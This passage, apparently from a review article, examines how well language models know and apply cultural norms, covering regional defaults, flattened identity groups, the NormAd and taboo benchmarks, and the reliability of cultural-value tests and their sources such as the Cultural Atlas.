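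A region had a shared answer to a question if at least four of its five participants agreed. For 132 questions, all five regions had a shared answer, but that answer was the same in every region for only 52 of them (39.4 per cent). The scoring was strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about festive fabrics, and five people can't represent a region of India. People within a region also disagreed. Of the 515 questions that had a shared answer in at least one region, eastern India had one for only 54 per cent.

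The researchers then gave eight models the regions' answers as options without saying where each came from. All eight chose central and northern answers more often than chance. The researchers attribute this partly to the amount of Hindi text on the web and the reach of Bollywood. A model can thus default to certain regions within a country, as well as to certain countries, and a prompt that names only India won't reveal the regional default.

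### Flattened groups and caricatures

Similar problems affect groups within the United States. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares answers from 3,200 people with those of four models answering as members of 16 identity groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision. The study collected 100 answers to each question from each group and each model.

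On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Making GPT-4's word choices more random didn't fix this, because the text turned into nonsense before its meanings varied as much as people's.

Some answers also sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues explain that text mentioning an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members.

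Their explanation for the lack of variety, that the basic training method rewards likely text, is less convincing. This method penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If a sentence continues one way in 70 per cent of the training text and another way in 30 per cent, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which preserves the split. Later tuning is a more likely cause, as is training text that describes a group as if all its members were alike. All four models date from 2023, but newer research has found the same narrowness. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models overestimate how common a subgroup's main opinion is, and *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models' simulated answers were much more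 concentrated than people's.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that group membership influenced answers in simulated surveys far more than it does in reality. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Country also had too much influence on the models' answers to the World Values Survey. These results seem to contradict the idea that models understate differences between groups, yet models do understate how much everyday norms differ between societies.

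Both can be true if models reduce the variation within countries even more than the variation between them. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 between countries and 1.5 within them. Country then accounts for 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25), or 10 per cent of the variance. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.25 both between and within countries, the differences between countries are half their real size and those within countries are a sixth, so country now accounts for 50 per cent of the variance.

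Adding variety to the answers isn't enough to fix this. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, two small models answered as individual Europeans, each described by up to 20 personal details. The stronger model's answers within a country had about 60 per cent of the human standard deviation, but 95 per cent of that variation was random and changed from run to run. The correlation with the real individuals' answers was about 0.03, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21.

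It may work better to ask a model directly for proportions, such as the share of Iranians who think a young bachelor should live alone. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described a group's range of answers better than they reproduced it by answering as its members.

### Broad labels

Many labels in norm collections cover groups far more varied than a country. MANGO has 143 statements about "Amazonian tribes", a label that covers hundreds of peoples with different languages and customs. That is almost twice as many statements as it has about the Maori. Another statement in MANGO is that "desert cultures" highly value hospitality.

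MANGO's filter may have made this worse. Nguyen and colleagues removed statements whose culture label contained a vague word such as "some", "many" or "few". The filter would therefore have deleted a statement about "some Amazonian tribes" but kept the same statement generalised to "Amazonian tribes".

Crowdworkers gave MANGO's statements an average of 1.61 out of 2 for avoiding stereotypes, but they agreed only weakly with each other, and just 42 per cent said they were very familiar with the cultures involved. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that statements generated by a model can't be traced to a source. A reader can't tell whether a claim about Amazonian tribes comes from a member of one of those peoples or from an adventure film.

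### Norms that have changed

A statement without a source also has no date. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on web text may miss changes in norms. Their example is marriage between religions in India, which is still uncommon but has gained some acceptance. A model trained on decades of writing about Indian marriage may report the older consensus as if it were current.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* found that norms have generally loosened, so a model that relied on older text should be too strict. In the 90-society comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, all four models rated behaviour as less appropriate than people did. But tuning that makes models cautious could have the same effect, so strictness alone doesn't show that their information is old. The models' estimates of how norms have changed were mostly poor, which is more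 direct evidence that they have missed some of the changes.

Change can also alter how much people disagree. *Worldwide divergence of values* found no general trend in disagreement about values within countries; it seems to be rising in some and falling in others. So updating a norm may take more than replacing an old rule with a new one. If younger Chinese workers reject 996 while their managers still expect it, "It is bad to work all of the time" and its opposite would each describe the views of only some people in China.

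## Do models apply the norms they can state?

As in the taxi example, a model that can explain a norm may still break it. To apply a norm, a model has to notice that the norm is relevant, judge whether an action follows it, and use that judgement in its advice or its own behaviour. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. ScopeBench showed, for example, that a model can classify a norm correctly but fail to correct a user's mistake about it.

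### Judging a story

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, was one of the first large tests of whether models apply the norms they can state. It took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and used GPT-4 to turn them into about 2,600 short stories. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested has to decide whether this is acceptable. For Egypt the expected answer is no, because guests there should leave a little food.

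The stories never name a country. The researchers gave each model one of three kinds of context separately: the country alone, the country and a broad value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the rule of thumb itself. A model given the rule only has to compare it with the story and doesn't need to know anything about Egypt.

The table shows the percentage of stories judged correctly. The scores for the two newer models come from *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which used a corrected version of the stories.

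| | Rule | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 62 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 | 63 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 72 | 65 |
| People | 96 | 92 | not tested |

The human scores come from small groups. Two graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule, and three students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country.

Even with the rule, GPT-4 got about one story in eight wrong. Most of the errors came from stories that had nothing to do with the rule, although Rao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble adapting to cultural nuance. The correct answer for these stories was "neither", which models could choose instead of "yes" or "no". In one example, the rule is that it is fine to compliment the food whatever one thinks of it, and in the story Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Asked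 whether Alex's behaviour was socially acceptable, most people would surely say yes, but the expected answer is "neither".

When given the rule, the five best models in the original study averaged 94 per cent on acceptable behaviour, 85 per cent on violations and 42 per cent on "neither". The "neither" cases therefore account for nearly three-quarters of their errors.

Singh and colleagues point out that a single answer combines two decisions, whether the rule applies and whether the action follows it. The prompt also never explained what "neither" meant. When they added a definition, seven newer models' accuracy on "neither" stories rose from 47 to 80 per cent, although the models misjudged more of the other stories. A clause that permitted the answer without defining it raised accuracy on "neither" stories to 66 per cent, so some of the original errors came from models avoiding an unexplained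 option.

Separating the answers gives a clearer picture of the two strongest models:

| Expected answer | Gemini, rule (%) | Gemini, country only (%) | Luna, rule (%) | Luna, country only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 96.3 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 96.5 |
| Unacceptable | 96.9 | 91.4 | 96.2 | 62.3 |
| Neither | 84.1 | 0.0 | 71.8 | 1.0 |

A model given only the country can't work out that the answer is "neither", because that depends on a rule it never sees. Stories with that answer make up 30 per cent of the test, so a model that judged all the others perfectly would score only about 70 per cent. Gemini scored 65 per cent, so it got about 94 per cent of the others right. Luna missed 38 per cent of violations when given only the country, but 4 per cent when given the rule. Luna can apply these rules once it has them, but often fails to recall them or to realise that they are relevant.

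The same flaw makes another result hard to interpret. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 scored 59 per cent on NormAd when no country was named and 54 per cent when one was. Naming the country may have led the model to misjudge norms, or only to answer "neither" less often.

Some small models had trouble applying the rules. Singh and colleagues asked separately whether each rule was relevant to its story. The answer shouldn't depend on whether the character obeyed the rule, but three of the five small models answered "does not apply" 55 to 60 percentage points more often when the character had broken it. They seem to have mistaken broken rules for irrelevant ones. For Gemini and Luna, the difference was less than one point.

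### From recognising a norm to using it

Judging a story is easier than giving advice because the question already points to the behaviour that matters. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested both tasks on the same 9,261 scenarios, also based on the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. According to the Atlas, the host should put it aside and open it later.

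When the prompt named the country, three open models picked the documented behaviour over its opposite 76 to 87 per cent of the time. When they wrote advice freely, only 58 to 75 per cent of their answers matched the norm. The difference somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing between two options is right half the time and written answers counted only if they matched fully. Still, a model that knows when Indonesians open presents may not mention it unless it is given as one of the options.

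In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid norms more deliberately. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models about each taboo directly, then hid it in an ordinary request, such as (to invent an example) how to wrap a green hat for a colleague in Beijing.

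In 68 per cent of the English cases, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo when asked directly but went along with the hidden version. It recognised the taboo and avoided the hidden version in only 27 per cent. By these figures, it knew about 95 per cent of the taboos, yet it answered only 76 per cent of the direct questions correctly. Each taboo had more than three direct questions on average, so one correct answer may have been enough to count it as known. If so, the test overstates how often the model ignored a taboo it reliably knew.

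Training one small model to avoid the traps cut its violations from 68 to 22 per cent. But its accuracy on direct questions fell from 76 to 69 per cent because it began to report taboos that don't exist, such as one against giving a green hat as a present in Saudi Arabia.

*Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) tested models that browsed shopping sites and discussion forums for a user. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), these agents showed awareness of the relevant norms less than 10 per cent of the time and broke them more than 40 per cent of the time. Models did much better in chat. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

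People don't always act on their stated values either. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that ten models reported in a questionnaire with the choices they made in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans, but each figure rests on only ten values, so the difference means little. The models' choices were much more uniform than people's, correlating at 0.99 or more with one another, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

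### Advice on personal dilemmas

Unlike most people who ask about etiquette, someone with a personal dilemma may not want to follow the norm. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the April 2026 study discussed earlier for its language results, put ten such dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career.

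Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The researcher then subtracted a score for the user's country, based on a related question in the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist. By topic, the gap was widest for women's careers and arranged marriage. Only the dilemma about challenging a manager drew clearly more deferential advice than the survey scores implied.

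The advice varied less than these gaps suggest. Its average score was about 3.9 for Nigeria, 3.7 for Japan and 3.0 for India, so the contrast between Nigeria and Japan comes almost entirely from the survey scores, which are doubtful. For attitudes to divorce, Japan gets the maximum of 5.00 and Nigeria the minimum of 1.00. The researcher's explanation is that these national averages fell at the very end of the answer scale, which would require everyone surveyed in Japan to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries. In that case, a survey score of 5 means that a country is among the most individualist surveyed, while an advice score of 5 means that the advice is strongly individualist, so subtracting one from the other doesn't produce a meaningful gap.

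The study's main worked example also conflicts with its full table. The example gives India a survey score of 2.08 for attitudes to women's careers, but the table gives 1.00. The 2.08 appears to be India's average over all five survey questions. With the table's figure, the gap in the example would be 2.90 instead of 1.82.

The other measurements are rough too. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, Google Translate produced the non-English prompts, and the survey question used for arranged marriage was about divorce.

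The dilemmas also show what the user wants. The newly married woman writes, "I do not want to give up my career." Advice that supports her may reflect Western individualism, but the model could also just be responding to her stated wish. The study didn't survey people in any of the ten countries about what advice they would have wanted.

### Norms in conversation

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to look for broken norms in open-ended replies. It distinguishes norms between people, such as when to arrive at a party, from norms between a user and an AI system. A reply can break the first kind by giving bad advice, and the second by being rude or asking uninvited about the user's wealth.

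Their method creates 40 prompts for each norm by combining four kinds of request with five kinds of situation, with and without the country's name. Some prompts encourage the model to break the norm, and others are unrelated to it. One language model picks out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judges whether the reply broke them. The researchers tested three models this way, using the norms from NormAd. The table shows how often the replies broke a norm, in per cent.

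| Model | Between people, no country named | Between people, country named | User and AI, no country named | User and AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Only Gemini clearly improved when the country was named, and only on norms between people. This is surprising, because the norms a model should follow depend on the country. All three models broke fewer norms of Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than of China or South Korea.

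Cheng and colleagues present these results as a demonstration. No human experts checked the judging models, which may have misread some replies or applied norms too broadly. The rates also depend on the mix of prompts. Many prompts were written to provoke a violation, so the rates don't show how often users encounter one. The prompts are more natural than multiple-choice questions, but they are generated requests with single replies, not real conversations.

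### Dilemmas instead of survey questions

Free replies are realistic but hard to score, while survey questions are easy to score but often get evasive answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, June 2026) tries a compromise. For example, instead of asking how important religion is, it describes a company that wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support the policy (A) or oppose it (B).

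The researchers don't wait for the model to write an answer. They read the raw scores it gives to the letters A and B, and calculate

*P* = *e*<sup>*z*₊</sup> / (*e*<sup>*z*₊</sup> + *e*<sup>*z*₋</sup>),

where *z*₊ is the score for the more secular or self-expressive option and *z*₋ is the score for the other. If the first letter is three times as likely as the second, *P* is 0.75. This captures how strongly the model leans towards an option, which a single written answer would hide.

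One study tested three small open models on 300 dilemmas, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as target countries. Llama refused up to 30 per cent of direct survey questions, and 40 per cent of Qwen's answers to them were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. The dilemmas always gave a usable measurement, and placed all three models further towards secular and self-expressive values than the direct questions had.

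The researchers gave both versions to 65 people in Vietnam to check that the dilemmas measured the intended values. Answers to the two versions were significantly related for six of the ten values. The other four dilemma types may measure something else, and even the holiday example is ambiguous, since a devout member of a religious minority might welcome elective holidays.

The researchers also convert *P* to the survey's scale, and so treat a model's certainty as strength of opinion. A model might be 90 per cent likely to support elective holidays and still rate religion as fairly important. The method works better for comparing models on the same dilemmas than for placing them on a map beside countries.

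### Looking inside the model

Probabilities are still a form of output. Arif and colleagues also examined what happened inside their three models as they processed a prompt, to find out why the models so readily accepted false statements about a country.

In this part of the study, the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of the documented norm, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of written advice that matched the documented norm fell to 18 per cent for Llama, 16 per cent for Gemma and 43 per cent for Qwen. All three did better when the prompt contained no cultural information.

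A wrong answer could mean that the model had not learned the norm, or that it had learned the norm but the false statement overrode it. To find out which, the researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from using the false statement by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the real norm. It covers only scenarios that the models had answered correctly when given just the country.

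| False statement | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| Blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 85.7 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that the models kept their knowledge but didn't use it. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because blocking a statement everywhere is almost the same as deleting it. Across all the scenarios, Llama matched the norm 58.0 per cent of the time when the statement was blocked and 58.8 per cent when it was never in the prompt. Nearly the same test could therefore be run by deleting the statement, without looking inside the model.

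Blocking the statement in just four of Llama's 32 layers, all near the middle, had 73 per cent of the full effect. True statements took effect at the same depth as false ones, which suggests that the models processed both in the same way and did little to check them against what they had learned in training. The researchers could also use a model's internal state before it began its answer to predict fairly well whether it would answer in line with the false statement.

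Measurements of a model's internal state can also support findings about its default, without anyone scoring its answers. The researchers measured how much naming each of the 75 countries in a prompt changed this state. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models, so a prompt that named no country left them in nearly the same state as one about the United States. This fits the finding that models' default ratings of everyday behaviour are close to their descriptions of American norms.

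How the prompt presented a false norm mattered more than whether it named the country. Only 5 to 8 per cent of answers matched the real norm when the prompt credited the false one to a guide to local customs, compared with 31 to 86 per cent when it described the same false norm as hearsay. Training on examples of false norms raised the models' resistance to between 85 and 92 per cent, but made them 5 to 7 points worse at following true ones. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead.

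### Should a model follow local norms?

These studies mostly treat a mismatch with local norms as a failure. Rao and colleagues argue that if models do not adapt, people from some cultures will get worse service and may feel alienated. They compare adaptation to the way people switch cultural codes when they move between groups.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that aligning AI systems with human norms requires the ability to work out, from interaction alone, which rules a community enforces. Pretraining can't supply all of these rules, because norms are too numerous and change too quickly. Communities also enforce many arbitrary norms, such as dress codes.

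Researchers tested whether a newcomer model could work out an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The newcomer could discuss exam questions with two other models only if it followed the rule. Otherwise, they replied "No response." The newcomer had only a record of earlier discussions to learn from and rarely worked out the rule, even when the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Adding a component designed to infer rules helped, but the models then also copied quirks that nobody enforced, which means they couldn't distinguish the community's norms from its habits.

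The opposing view is that describing a norm doesn't oblige anyone to endorse it. A model should accurately report the Iranian taboo that Saffari and colleagues recorded on a woman travelling abroad without her spouse's permission, but that doesn't mean it should advise an Iranian woman to stay at home. Some norms also survive only because people overestimate the support for them, as in the landlord example. A model that always recommended conforming would help keep such norms in place.

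Rao and colleagues warn that too much cultural adaptation can seem manipulative or deepen divisions between groups. They want models to follow users' stated preferences, with the option to turn adaptation off. But relying on users has risks too. Arif and colleagues point out that a model that accepts whatever users say about a culture can spread falsehoods, while one trained to resist such claims may reject a user's correct description of their own community.

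The right behaviour probably depends on whom the norm affects and how much they would lose by following it. An assistant that replies to a Tehran taxi driver is acting for a traveller who presumably doesn't want to cause offence, and insisting on paying costs only the fare, so ignoring taarof there is clearly a mistake. The woman whose family wants her to give up her career has much more to lose. Good advice would take her family's expectations seriously and explain what might happen if she refuses, but it could still support her decision to keep working.

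In the PACT scenarios, where a norm conflicts with somebody's wishes, Borah and colleagues found that models relaxed norms mainly when the stakes were low or the issue was comfort. The models kept to norms more when the scenario involved respect, ritual or family obligation, although family obligations often require the greatest personal sacrifice.

The scores in the advice study can't show whether models handle such cases well. Advice that weighs the family's expectations before supporting the woman's choice could get the same individualist score as advice that ignores her family. To distinguish the two, people from her country would have to judge whether the advice shows an understanding of the norm and, separately, whether they agree with the advice.

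## How far can the tests be trusted?

ScopeBench reports that the models' main error reversed when the answer format changed, although the norms stayed the same. Such a result may depend as much on the test as on the model. The human answers used as a standard can also be wrong, so a model may lose marks for a correct answer.

### When the layout changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that studies of models' cultural values often make:

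- Stability: a model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the form of the question changes.
- Extrapolability: if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer as a member of a given culture.

One study tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave stable answers to 180 opinion questions from international surveys. It reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries surveyed was 0.114. The format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that, so the same model could resemble one country in one format and a different country in another.

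Layout affects people's answers too. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a study that reworded World Values Survey questions and found that the models' answers shifted much as people's do. Khan and colleagues didn't measure how much their own changes would shift people's answers, so they haven't shown that models are less stable than people. But comparing a model's answers with a country's is reliable only if layout affects both in the same way.

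In a second experiment, the models rated pairs of job applications that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Their preferences shifted when they had to give reasons first, or when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The size of some of these shifts is uncertain because the paper's formula for comparing two conditions multiplies each average by that condition's share of the ratings before subtracting. Two identical averages would appear to differ if one condition had more ratings.

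When the researchers grouped countries using only a few of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. This happened with both the real national scores and the models' answers. A model's resemblance to Japan on individualism is therefore weak evidence that it resembles Japan on the other five dimensions.

In the steerability test, the models answered the survey questions as if they were people from each of the 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from people's real answers as the countries' answers were from one another. After software optimised the prompt using real answers to half the questions, the ratio was still 1.94. By this measure, another country's answers would, on average, be a better guide to a country's opinion than a model's.

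The 6.14 is suspiciously high. If countries typically differ by at least 0.11 per question, the models were off by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random answers would be off by only about 0.4. The models may have applied the scale incorrectly, or the software may have parsed their replies incorrectly. The 1.94 is more believable, but part of it may come from rounding. A model has to choose one of four options, while a national average can fall between them, and rounding to the nearest option can add an error of as much as 0.17 per question.

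In the last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original prompts had forced GPT-4o to choose between options such as saving lives in one country or another, with no neutral option. When Khan and colleagues did the same, GPT-4o favoured some countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that in every comparison between the 11 countries. GPT-4o may have no preference unless a prompt forces one, or it may have a slight preference that it states only when it can't decline to choose. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows that the original finding depended on leaving out a neutral option.

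### Do the rankings hold?

Even if a model's score changes with the test, the scores might still show which models lean furthest in a certain direction. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 224 short dilemmas and 20 models. Each dilemma has two defensible options, one of which is either more secular or more "emancipative" (favouring personal freedom over obedience), depending on the dilemma. A model's score is the share of dilemmas in which it picks the more secular or emancipative option.

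The scores varied widely with the model's role and the topic. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 per cent of the time when acting for a user. They chose it in 76 per cent of family dilemmas and 55 per cent of scientific ones. Each role and topic had its own dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas may explain some of this variation.

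The next table shows how well the models' rankings agreed when one thing changed. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The dilemmas differed between roles and between topics, so even perfectly consistent models could not reach 1 in those comparisons. The researchers estimated the highest possible values by shuffling the dilemmas.

| What changed | Secular ranking | Highest possible | Emancipative ranking | Highest possible |
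|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness setting | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Topic | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Role | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds across roles. This is fair for models at the extremes, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came first or second in every role on both rankings. But the conclusion overstates how stable the middle is, since T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative ranking when its role changed.

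A stable ranking could also come from a habit unrelated to values, such as picking the second option. The main test never changed the order of the options. In the 141 dilemmas whose options the researchers could classify automatically, the secular or emancipative option came second 129 times. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role and both languages. The researchers had found no substantial effect of order in a pilot, but its records don't include which models they used or how large the effect was.

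Such habits can have a very large effect. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, and their answers to opposite statements had correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

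GYROval also used only one prompt template, so it can't show whether the ranking would change if the prompt were worded differently. Even a ranking that is stable in one format may differ in another. In another study that Didenko and colleagues cite, the order of a model's values in a questionnaire had almost no relation to their order when the model wrote freely about situations (a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 models).

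### Findings that survived a new wording

Eriksson and colleagues tested different wordings in their 90-society study. They gave all four models 30 of the 150 scenarios again, using two new prompts. The original prompt had asked for the average rating that survey participants would give. One new prompt asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was, and the other kept the original question but used a scale from 0 to 100. With the original prompt, this made 12 combinations of model and prompt.

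The models made societies look too alike in all 12 combinations, with an average compression of 0.39 to 0.55. The cross-cultural correlations, which the researchers had not singled out for this check, also stayed low, at 0.21 to 0.33. The link between vulgarity and accuracy was positive every time, but its margin of error included zero in nine combinations, so that finding is less secure.

Wording made some difference. Asking directly brought every model's compression closer to 1, and Gemini's rose from 0.39 to 0.52. The main prompt was missing a space before each scenario because of a typing error, but restoring it in a large subset barely changed the results.

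A data-processing error had a larger effect than the missing space. The software at first stored only 15.6 per cent of GPT-5's ratings, which gave a compression of 0.58 and a correlation of 0.21. With all the ratings, recovered from the saved replies, the compression was 0.49 and the correlation was 0.27. The team's preregistered predictions concerned only the other three models, so the error didn't affect the tests of those predictions.

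Because models' answers are unstable, claims based on a single score, such as how individualist a model is or which country it most resembles, are the least reliable. Small differences between models and preferences that appear in only one format are also doubtful. Comparisons within one format are more reliable, because a bias that affects both sides equally will partly cancel out. The finding that models understate differences between societies is more reliable still, since it held for several models, wordings and scales.

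Claims about which country a model is "most similar" to have another weakness. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' value profiles for different countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. A country whose people also score near the middle will match such a model well, even if the model has learned nothing about that country. Researchers should therefore check whether a model matches countries better than one fixed set of answers would.

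### Who wrote the Cultural Atlas?

The stories in NORMAD and the scenarios in *The Culture Within* both take their norms from the Cultural Atlas. The Atlas began in 2016 as a partnership between Mosaica, the Australian broadcaster SBS and Multicultural NSW, according to *CultureScore* (2026), a test of video generators that also uses the Atlas.

According to Cultural Atlas' *Our Process*, researchers do initial reading, interview members of the community and revise the text. Community members, researchers and academics then review it, SBS makes a final check, and readers can submit corrections after publication. The Cultural Atlas credits researchers, editors, translators, religious leaders and "members of the Australian community" who are familiar with or have roots in different cultures.

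This is a careful process for a guidebook, but it doesn't measure how many people follow a norm. If the Atlas reports that Indonesians open presents later, a test counts the opposite answer as wrong, whether 55 or 95 per cent of them would agree with the Atlas.

Rao and colleagues note that the Atlas aims to educate the Australian public, so its writers have good reason to include whatever might surprise an Australian and leave out what both countries share. SBS's *The Cultural Atlas* (2018) gives population data in each country's entry for both the home country and its diaspora in Australia. If many of the interviewees live in Australia, they may describe customs as they remember them or as their families practise them there.

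Because so many tests use the same source, their results aren't independent. Cheng and colleagues reused NORMAD's norms in *Cultural Compass*. *NormViz* (2026), a test with images, uses norms from NORMAD and two other collections, restructured by GPT-4o. A mistake in the Atlas could therefore make a model look wrong in several studies.

*CCBENCH* (2026) shows how norms can also change between source and test. Its researchers used a model to extract norms from Mosaica's health profiles of six cultures, including Afghan and Maori. They prompted it to turn norms about communication into norms about communicating with an AI, and suggested leaving out norms about respectful titles. The resulting norms may be sensible, but a rule about how Afghan patients speak to a doctor is not evidence of how they want to speak to software.

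### Few people, often living elsewhere

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, but many panels are tiny. Tonga and colleagues had two judges per country, and Liu and colleagues had five raters per rule. If 60 per cent of a country's people accept a behaviour, most of a random panel of five would still be against it about 32 per cent of the time. With a panel of 50, that falls to about 6 per cent.

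Recruiting more people won't help if they all come from the wrong group. Liu and colleagues' raters lived in the United States or Canada, and emigrants can know a culture well but still miss recent changes to it. Heritage speakers of Persian did worse than native speakers on the taarof scenes.

The everyday-norms survey has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It reached people in 90 societies, but they were volunteers and mostly students. The number of ratings behind each average ranged from 1 to 217. When Eriksson and colleagues left out averages with fewer than 20 ratings, 83 societies remained. The results were much the same, with compression of 0.45 to 0.53 and correlations of 0.25 to 0.33. This rules out very small samples as the main explanation for the models' poor results, though it doesn't correct for who volunteered.

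### When models write and grade the test

Arif and colleagues relied on models at nearly every stage of *The Culture Within*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracted the norms from the Atlas and wrote the scenarios, the false norms and the answer options. Two other models graded the advice.

Three people rated samples of the scenarios and gave them an average of 4.79 out of 5 for reflecting the documented norm. They checked only whether DeepSeek had followed the Atlas, so the answer key could still be wrong if the Atlas is wrong.

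People also checked 105 of the grading judgements. They agreed with the two judge models 86 and 87 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with each other on 94 per cent of all the responses. The two samples differ, but the gap may mean that a second judge model repeats the first one's mistakes. The judges were at least strict, since people also accepted 96 per cent of the answers that a judge had accepted.

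Both judges, Gemma and Qwen, came from the same families as two of the three models tested. If judges give higher scores to text that resembles their own, those two models could have an advantage over Llama. Comparing the same model with and without a country name is less risky, because the bias should affect both results. As with self-verification, a judge from another family, or better still a person from the culture, would be safer.

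### Starting with people

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues proposed that researchers answer three questions before trying to align a model with a culture: whose values to represent, in which situations to observe them, and what counts as evidence of them. Their dataset, Re³Culture, applies this approach to four Asian countries, with more than 150 people from each.

The researchers recruited people of different ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. On average, the values of demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 points, while those of different cultures differed by 0.354. Small groups have noisier averages, which may inflate the within-culture figure, but the comparison suggests that a panel of similar people can be almost as misleading as one from the wrong country.

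For the second, participants chose situations that they rated as realistic, important in their culture and distinctive of it. The researchers then tested whether a person's answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values the person would put first in those situations. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A language model had translated the values people named into the questionnaire's categories, and its errors may have lowered the score. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a questionnaire to predict what people expect in a particular case.

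Participants ranked the values that mattered in a situation and wrote a response. They did this separately for their own view and for what they believed their community expected, a distinction the landlord survey needed. When models simulated community members, their answers were generally closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own views, and generally closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older people.

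Yao and colleagues also explain why people's choices between two chatbot replies are poor evidence of their values. In an existing dataset of such choices, 11.4 per cent of people's explanations mentioned values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness.

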